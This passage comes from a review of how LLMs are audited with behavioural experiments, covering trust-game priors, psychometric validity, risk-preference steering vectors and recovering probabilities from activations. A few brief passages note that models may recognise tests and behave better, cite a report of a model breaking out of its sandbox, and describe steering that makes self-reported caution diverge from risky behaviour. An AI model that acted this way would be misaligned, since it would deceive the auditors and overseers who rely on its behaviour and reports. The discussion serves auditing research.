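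For most models, the chains settled within 20 rounds. A model that merely repeated the fraction it saw would probably have failed this test, because its chains would have stayed near their different starting points for much longer. GPT-4.1's distribution was closest to the human one, with a divergence of 0.130, where zero means identical. The distributions for Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.2 put player B's returns lower than the human distribution did. Those for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two peaks, which would fit an assumption that there are two kinds of player.

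### What an auditor could conclude

An auditor wants to know how a model will behave in use, so the elicited prior should predict the model's own choices. Siyu Yan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 by having it play B after seeing one earlier exchange. Predictions from the elicited prior had a typical error of 0.119, compared with 0.127 for the human prior and 0.161 for a uniform one. The human prior alone gave about four fifths of the elicited prior's improvement over the uniform one. The comparison is least informative for GPT-4.1, because its prior is the closest to the human one, so Grok-4.1-Fast would have been a better test.

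The study also treats its results as a measure of the models' own trustworthiness, but the prompt asks what another player will do. Someone can expect strangers to return a third of the money and still return half themselves. GPT-5.2's low estimates may only reflect a more pessimistic picture of people, or a more accurate picture of some group of them.

Other researchers have had models play the game themselves. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) describes a "collapse" of trusting behavior in newer GPT models. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard played single and repeated games, with instructions to be selfish, unselfish or neither. An auditor interested in how a model behaves would learn more from such games than from the model's predictions about strangers.

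Siyu Yan and colleagues also looked for a link between priors and safety, using three benchmarks. Models with riskier answers on one of them, FORTRESS, tended to have more human-like priors (r = −0.58, p = 0.039), but the other two benchmarks showed no significant link. With three independent tests, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will reach p < 0.05 by luck. The FORTRESS comparison probably included only about 13 models, since the same correlation across all 20 would give a p-value of about 0.007. An auditor should treat the link as an idea to test on new models.

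In a second experiment, the researchers changed the description of player A, the person who sends the money. GPT-4.1's average expected return ranged from 0.298 to 0.447. To explain the differences, the researchers described A as high or low in warmth and in competence. The expected return was 0.184 when A was low in both. High competence alone raised it by 0.017, and high warmth alone raised it by 0.161. When A was high in both, the expected return was 0.448.

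They then asked GPT-4.1 to rate real people. It gave Elon Musk 0.40 for warmth and 0.99 for competence, and Mahatma Gandhi 0.95 and 0.90. The formula predicts returns of about 0.30 to Musk and 0.43 to Gandhi from these ratings. The formula explained 81% of the variation in the elicited returns across all the descriptions.

The researchers suggest that the differences may reflect how people would treat these players, but they had no human data to check this. Both the ratings and the predictions came from GPT-4.1, so the close fit mainly shows that the model applies its stereotypes consistently, which is still useful in an audit for unequal treatment. The differences between descriptions are more reliable than the levels, because comparing two descriptions cancels out any wording effect that is the same for all of them.

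### Whether human tests are valid for machines

Some critics object to using human tests on LLMs at all. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular group of people and check that the answers to its questions vary together as their theory predicts. To compare two groups, they need measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same level of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to.

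A model can get an average score similar to people's without answering the questions as people do. Personality tests often include reversed questions, for which agreement lowers the score, so a model that gives the same answer to every question can get a middling score, as people typically do. Likewise, a model that answers 0.5 to every probability question can reproduce the human pattern of incoherence.

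This criticism applies less to the elicited priors than to personality tests, because the fraction of money a player returns has a clear meaning without any theory of traits. But it applies fully once researchers call that fraction the model's trustworthiness.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models with questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Most models were about as consistent as people when the questions were reworded. But many changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

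They then compared the scores with behaviour in realistic tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users. For sexism and racism, models with better scores tended to behave worse. Each comparison used only one task and 16 models, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but the scores clearly didn't predict behaviour in these tasks.

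Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter may not. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) also criticizes human questionnaires for making their purpose obvious. The word-association test partly avoids this problem because it doesn't ask for an opinion.

A test may also have appeared in a model's training data. Researchers can reword the questions, as Jung and colleagues did, but this doesn't help if the model has learned the typical results. Economists have published thousands of Trust Game experiments, and the prompt that Siyu Yan and colleagues used describes the standard game, so GPT-4.1's answers may have matched people's because it had learned from accounts of those experiments. Published research is a legitimate source for a model's beliefs about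 people, so the match can still help measure those beliefs, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model itself would behave.

Defenders of behavioural testing accept many of these points. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, agree that answers depend on wording and that a model can match human behaviour without explaining it. They recommend that researchers compare several models with simple baselines, measure the same thing in more than one way, and then look inside the network. They are mainly interested in models as theories of human thinking, but the advice suits audits too. The uniform and human priors in the Trust Game study are such baselines, and without them the elicited prior's error of 0.119 would be hard to interpret.

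Xie and Qiu (2026), in *Simulating Human Participants with Large Language Models*, argue that training a model to give acceptable answers makes its answers a "strategically optimized expression" rather than a faithful report of what it has learned. They still recommend studying LLMs as subjects in their own right, because the resulting biases are informative about the models. Jung and colleagues also want behavioural tests, provided they resemble the model's actual use. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can change one detail of a prompt and rerun the same model, a kind of experimental control that psychologists rarely have.

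Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far to interpret the results. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models. The models' answers therefore differ systematically, but questionnaires with different names may largely measure the same thing. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) proposes requiring more validation for stronger claims. By that standard, stable answers might support the claim that GPT-4.1 expects people to return about 37% of the money, but not the claim that the model is trustworthy.

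### How the test situation affects the answer

Even a well-chosen question may get a different answer depending on the text before it. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Haijiang Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) argues that human-written text is less familiar to a model than its own. A model starting to answer a human prompt is therefore less certain what should follow and relies more on its prior. It plans further answers more reliably as its own text accumulates.

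The researchers tested two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In the first experiment, each model wrote lists of 60 guesses at people's heights, and the researchers tried to predict the guesses from the model's activations eight tokens earlier. The predictions improved as the lists grew, until they explained nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. The researchers take this as a sign of better planning, but they ran the models at temperature 0, which can make text repetitive, and repetition would also make later numbers easier to predict.

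In the second experiment, the models continued a list of 64 random numbers with a fixed average, and then continued a list containing only their own numbers. When the true average was 10, Llama's first new number averaged −1.9 after the random list and 9.4 after its own. Llama's first numbers differed significantly between the two lists for five of the seven averages tested, but they were closer to the true average after its own list in only three of those five. Qwen showed no significant differences.

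The evidence that models plan better from their own text is therefore mixed. The errors in the first answers still matter for iterated in-context learning, because each round uses a model's first answer to a human-written prompt. If Haijiang Yan and colleagues are right, an elicited prior also depends on how familiar the wording is to the model. An auditor could check this by rerunning the chains with several differently worded prompts, including one that the model has rewritten.

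A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that this Anthropic model is less prone to breaking out of its sandbox, a restricted environment for running software. An auditor can't tell from such a result alone whether a model has become safer or only better at spotting tests.

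The prompt in the Trust Game study openly describes an experiment, so there was no hidden test for the models to detect. The question was also about a stranger, which left little reason for self-flattering answers. Asking how much the model itself would return is closer to testing its own conduct, but the answer is more likely to be skewed toward what looks admirable. An auditor could check for this by putting the same choice into an ordinary task, such as dividing a refund between two companies, and comparing the model's generosity there with its generosity in the game.

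## Linking behaviour to a model's internal activations

Behavioural tests can describe a preference or an expectation without showing what inside the network produces it. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network through its internal components, but each layer has thousands of activations, so a researcher needs some idea of what to look for.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, described their behavioural methods as complementary to reading concepts from a network's neurons. Researchers would use behaviour to decide what to look for, and interventions of the kind that Ku and colleagues recommend to test whether what they find matters. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly recommends checking whether circuits in LLMs work like human working memory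 or attention control.

Zhu, Haijiang Yan and Griffiths tried to link models' behaviour to their internal activations in two 2025 papers, one about attitudes to risk and one about the probabilities of dice rolls.

### Measuring preferences with a chain of choices

The risk study relies on a form of MCMC in which the model chooses between two options, instead of giving a number as in iterated in-context learning. Psychologists had already used it with people. In the 2024 paper, Zhu and colleagues used it to find which colours GPT-4 associates with six objects. They showed GPT-4 two colour codes and asked which better matched, for example, a strawberry. They kept the chosen code, set it against a new one, and repeated this 500 times in each of four chains. For four of the six objects, MCMC came closer to people's associations than the three other methods, which included asking for a colour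 directly. The match was still poor, with distances from 0.81 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Part of that distance may be noise, since they compared 500 samples at a time across 1,800 colour cells.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, replaced the colours with gambles. Every gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities differed. At each step, the model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, chose between two gambles, and the researchers kept the one it chose and replaced the other with a new random gamble. They shuffled the order of the options and never showed the model its earlier choices. The chain ran for 3,000 choices.

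The method assumes that the model chooses in proportion to its preferences:

P(choose new) = π(new) / (π(new) + π(kept))

Here π is the strength of the model's preference for a gamble. If the new gamble is three times as preferred as the kept one, the model should choose it 75% of the time. The chain reveals these strengths because, in the long run, the time it spends at each gamble is proportional to π. For example, if there are only two gambles, X and Y, and the model prefers X by three to one, the chain leaves X on 25% of turns and Y on 75%, so it ends up spending three quarters of its time at X.

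A researcher can test the assumption by checking whether the odds multiply. If a model prefers A to B by three to one and B to C by three to one, it should prefer A to C by nine to one. A model that always picked its favourite would fail this test. Its chain would move toward that gamble and stay there, so the researcher would learn which gamble the model preferred but not how strongly.

Gemma's preferences did not look like those predicted by either of the two main theories of human choice. In expected utility theory, people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. On a triangle representing all the possible gambles, the lines joining equally attractive gambles are therefore straight and parallel. In cumulative prospect theory, people also distort the probabilities, and the lines fan out. Zhu and colleagues compared the patterns by eye and plotted prospect theory's predictions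 for only one set of parameters, so the theory might fit better with different ones.

They also measured Gemma's preferences over the same gambles with certainty equivalents, a standard method in economics for finding how much guaranteed money a gamble is worth to someone. Gemma's answers gave a coarser picture than the chain did, so two methods meant to measure the same preferences disagreed to some extent even before the researchers looked inside the network.

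### From preferences to a steering vector

Next, Zhu and colleagues asked Gemma to say in one word how much each gamble appealed to it, and recorded its activations. They then used Lasso regression to predict the preferences found by MCMC from these activations. This method gives each activation a weight and penalises large weights, so that many become zero. The weights form the steering vector. After scaling it to a length of 1, the researchers added it to the activations at every token while the model worked on a new task:

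new activations = old activations + c × vector

A positive steering strength c should make the model more risk-seeking, and a negative c more cautious. The researchers tried several strengths, up to 900 in either direction. Testing a range was sensible because *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), a study of 50 behaviours, found that a trait becomes stronger and then weaker as steering increases.

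They compared the MCMC vector with two others. One came from the same regression but used certainty equivalents as the measure of preference. The other was the average difference between the activations for words such as "danger" and "gamble" and those for words such as "safety" and "certainty".

The first test used four gambles from research on human choice. One offered a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, and another between a 5% chance of $100 and a certain $5. The other two replaced these gains with losses. The MCMC and certainty-equivalent vectors moved Gemma's choices in the intended directions, while the word-list vector had little effect.

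In the second test, Gemma rated 150 real-world risks from 1 to 7, including bungee jumping, betting on horses and trusting a stranger with personal information. The MCMC vector changed the ratings most in both directions, though with positive steering its lead over the certainty-equivalent vector was narrow (t = 2.41, two-sided p ≈ 0.02). With negative steering, the word-list vector changed the ratings more than the certainty-equivalent vector did. This is an exception to Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that vectors based on the model's behaviour consistently outperformed the word-list vector.

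The researchers also had Gemma complete sentences about the same risks. With positive steering from the MCMC vector, the completion described stealing a cable television connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. With negative steering, it described this only as "not ethical". These examples illustrate what steering can do but do not measure its effect.

The smaller Gemma-2-2B always chose the risky option in the four gambles, and none of the vectors changed this. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to a ceiling effect, which explains why positive steering did not increase risk-taking but not why negative steering did not reduce it. The MCMC vector did change the smaller model's ratings of real-world risks, and it changed them more than the other two vectors did.

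### Whether the vector represents an attitude to risk

The regression predicts how attractive Gemma finds a gamble, which should depend on the likely winnings as well as the risk. The vector might therefore make all gambles seem more appealing. The four test gambles only partly rule this out, because the risky option is also the more gamble-like one.

The position of the options may also matter. In Zhu and colleagues' example prompt for this test, the risky gamble is option A. The vectors affected choices most in layers 39 and 41 of 42, close to the network's output. If the risky gamble was always A, a vector could change choices there just by making the letter A more likely. Repeating the test with the letters swapped would check for this.

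The ratings responded most to the MCMC vector in layer 8, a much earlier layer than for the choices. Zhu and colleagues compare this with evidence that perception comes before decision-making in people. This comparison could reflect a human-imposed narrative, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, calls a central difficulty of the field. The regression produced a different vector for each layer, and the researchers chose the best layer separately for each task. The results therefore do not show that a single internal direction controls both choices and ratings.

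*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test. It compared nine ways of making a steering vector in four open-weight models, using the same layers and equivalent strengths for every task. It also included steering with random vectors, a control that the study by Zhu and colleagues lacked. Any large enough change to the activations may alter an answer, so a vector needs to do better than random ones.

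Two of their methods, like MCMC steering, used the model's own choices. In one task, a player decides how many cards to turn over, risking a loss with each card. The researchers built a vector from the difference between situations where the model would turn over many cards and situations where it would turn over few. Vectors based on the model's choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations of method, model and task, with a typical effect 42 times the standard deviation for random vectors. This supports using behaviour to find an effective vector.

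But the vectors kept only 7% of their effect when applied to another risk-taking task, in which the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. They also barely changed the models' answers to questionnaires about personality and risk. Vectors made from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers but almost never the behaviour. In these models, a vector taken from choices in one task seems to capture something about that task rather than a general attitude to risk.

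Zhu and colleagues reported that their vectors did transfer from gambles to quite different tasks. The studies used different models and tasks, and rating how dangerous bungee jumping is differs from saying whether one would do it. Being able to choose a new layer for each task may also have helped. Rerunning the Gemma experiment with a fixed layer, and with random vectors for comparison, would show how much of the transfer remains.

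Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed questionnaire answers. By reversing one of them, they made reported and actual risk-taking move in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make its self-descriptions more cautious while making its behaviour riskier.

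### Recovering probabilities from activations

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) started from a rule of probability instead of a measured preference. They asked whether a model's activations contain more coherent probabilities than its answers do. They used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct again. They wrote 1,728 training questions, such as the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die, and paired each with a question about the opposite event, such as rolling any other number. Another 480 pairs, with different combinations of dice, formed the test set.

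For each question, the researchers recorded the model's final-layer activations at the last token. They then trained an autoencoder, a separate neural network, to compress these activations into ten hidden variables and reconstruct them. In half of the training, the autoencoder had to reproduce the original activations. In the other half, they reversed the sign of the first variable, left the other nine unchanged, and trained the autoencoder to produce the activations for the opposite event.

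The first variable therefore has to encode whatever changes when an event is replaced by its opposite. Zhu and colleagues interpret it as the event's log-odds, because log-odds change sign when this happens. For example, a probability of 1/6 has log-odds of −1.61, and the opposite event, with a probability of 5/6, has log-odds of 1.61. They never gave the autoencoder the true probabilities or Gemma's stated answers.

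The table shows the results for the 480 test pairs. Incoherence is the average distance between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities in a pair.

| Method | Incoherence | Correlation with true probability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated answers | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated answers, rescaled | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Autoencoder without the sign change | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
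| Linear probe | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |
| Both questions in one prompt, with reasoning | about 0 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

The autoencoder's probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones, but no more accurate. Rescaling, a far simpler method, produced even more coherent probabilities. It divides each answer by the total for the pair, so that answers of 0.3 and 0.9 become 0.25 and 0.75. The remaining incoherence of 0.002 equals one pair in 480, as would happen if Gemma had once answered 0 to both questions, since rescaling cannot fix two zeros. Zhu and colleagues report no significant difference in coherence between rescaling and the autoencoder, but their 95% confidence intervals suggest there is one (−0.002 to 0.006 for rescaling and 0.031 to 0.045 for the autoencoder).

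Letting Gemma see both questions and reason first gave better results than the autoencoder on every measure. With Llama-3.1-8B, the autoencoder reduced incoherence from 0.24 to 0.07 on the training questions, but the mean squared error rose from 0.097 to 0.113.

The Bayesian Sampler predicts totals of 1 only on average, so the incoherence of the stated answers is also not direct evidence against it. Totals for individual pairs can fall above or below 1. With eight samples and the weak prior used in the earlier examples, totals for pairs of 50% events would differ from 1 by about 0.16 on average. To test the theory, researchers would need to know whether these errors cancel out across pairs.

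### How much of the coherence is built in

Zhu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 1,728 pairs of questions to treat opposite events as opposites. They encoded the two questions in each pair separately, so the probabilities for a new pair could still fail to add up to 1, whereas encoding one question and reversing the sign to get the other probability would have guaranteed that they did. The autoencoder's low incoherence shows that it learned to treat opposite events as opposites and could do so with new dice, but not that Gemma has a coherent set of probabilities of its own.

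The version without the sign change was far less coherent, but its probabilities correlated almost as well with the true ones. The sign change therefore added a lot of coherence but little information about the dice.

The correlation with the true probabilities is better evidence about Gemma, because the autoencoder was never given them. The activations clearly contain information about how likely an event is. But the recovered probabilities also correlated at 0.90 with Gemma's stated answers, and the activations came from just before the network computes its output. The autoencoder may have mostly recovered the answer that Gemma was about to give.

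Results from an earlier layer hint more strongly that the model loses information before it answers. On the training questions, probabilities recovered from layer 37 correlated at 0.89 with the true ones, compared with 0.80 for the stated answers. This was one of nine layers the researchers examined, so the result needs checking on new questions.

The correlations were negative in layer 25 and the earlier layers they examined, probably because the training does not determine the sign of the first variable. Reversing that sign throughout the autoencoder would leave its performance unchanged. A researcher using this method on events with unknown probabilities therefore needs at least one event with a known probability to tell whether higher values of the variable mean higher or lower probabilities.

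The linear probe was not a fair baseline. It multiplied each activation by a weight and added up the results, using weights learned from the true probabilities. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's technical report on the model, lists 3,584 activations per token in each layer, but the training set had only 1,728 questions, or 3,456 counting the opposites. With more weights than examples, an unrestricted probe can usually fit the training answers perfectly without learning a rule that works elsewhere. This one did, with a correlation of 1.0 in training and −0.13 on the test. A fairer probe would penalise large weights, as the Lasso regression in the risk study did.

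The researchers did not alter Gemma's activations, but they describe doing so as a natural next step. They could change the activations along the recovered variable and check whether Gemma's stated probability moves as predicted. Without such a test, Gemma may not use the variable even though it can be read from the activations, as Dai and Fan found with the running count in some models.

### What an intervention can establish

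The risk study did intervene, and its vectors changed Gemma's behaviour. But a vector can change a behaviour even if it isn't what normally produces it. Zhu and colleagues say that more theoretical and mechanistic work is needed to establish a concrete link between the preferences they measured and the activations.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason for caution. For small changes, the effect of a steering vector v on the output is approximately

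change in output = c × J × v

where J is a matrix describing how the output responds to each activation. If some other vector u has no effect, so that J × u = 0, then v and v + u change the output equally. There are infinitely many such combinations whenever J has directions of this kind, and the output alone cannot show which one the model uses.

They tested this on two small models and five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector made little difference. In one case, two vectors for sentiment pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54) but had similar effects. Similar effects are weaker evidence than they seem, because two vectors that barely worked would also have similar effects. The mathematical point holds without the experiments, at least for small changes.

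Researchers can learn more by removing a direction from a model's activations than by adding one. Shah and colleagues recommend such ablations to test whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour. If removing the risk vector from Gemma's activations left its choices between gambles unchanged, the vector would not be necessary for those choices.

A behavioural theory can also predict how large the effect of an intervention should be. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did this with Bayes' rule:

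log-odds after the prompt = log-odds before it + evidence from the prompt

In their theory, steering changes the model's prior, which is the first term on the right, and examples in the prompt add to the second. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one, putting up to 128 examples of how the persona would answer in the prompt. They fitted the theory at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's answers at others. The predicted probabilities of those answers correlated at 0.98 with the actual ones.

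The theory also explains why a small amount of steering can have a sudden effect. Suppose the log-odds of a persona's answer start at −4, a probability of about 2%. Steering that adds 2 raises the probability to only 12%. If examples in the prompt have already added 3, the same steering raises it from 27% to 73%.

This is a closer match to the claimed complementarity, because the behavioural theory gives a numerical prediction that the intervention could have contradicted, whereas the risk study predicted only the direction of the change. Even so, a good fit does not show that Llama calculates odds internally, and the researchers tested intervention strengths within the range they used for fitting.

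All of these experiments used small open-weight models, with ten billion parameters or fewer. An outsider can run the chain of choices on a proprietary model through its chat interface, as the colour study did with GPT-4. But recording or changing activations requires access to the network itself, so only the developers of the most capable proprietary models, or auditors they give access to, can do this with those models.
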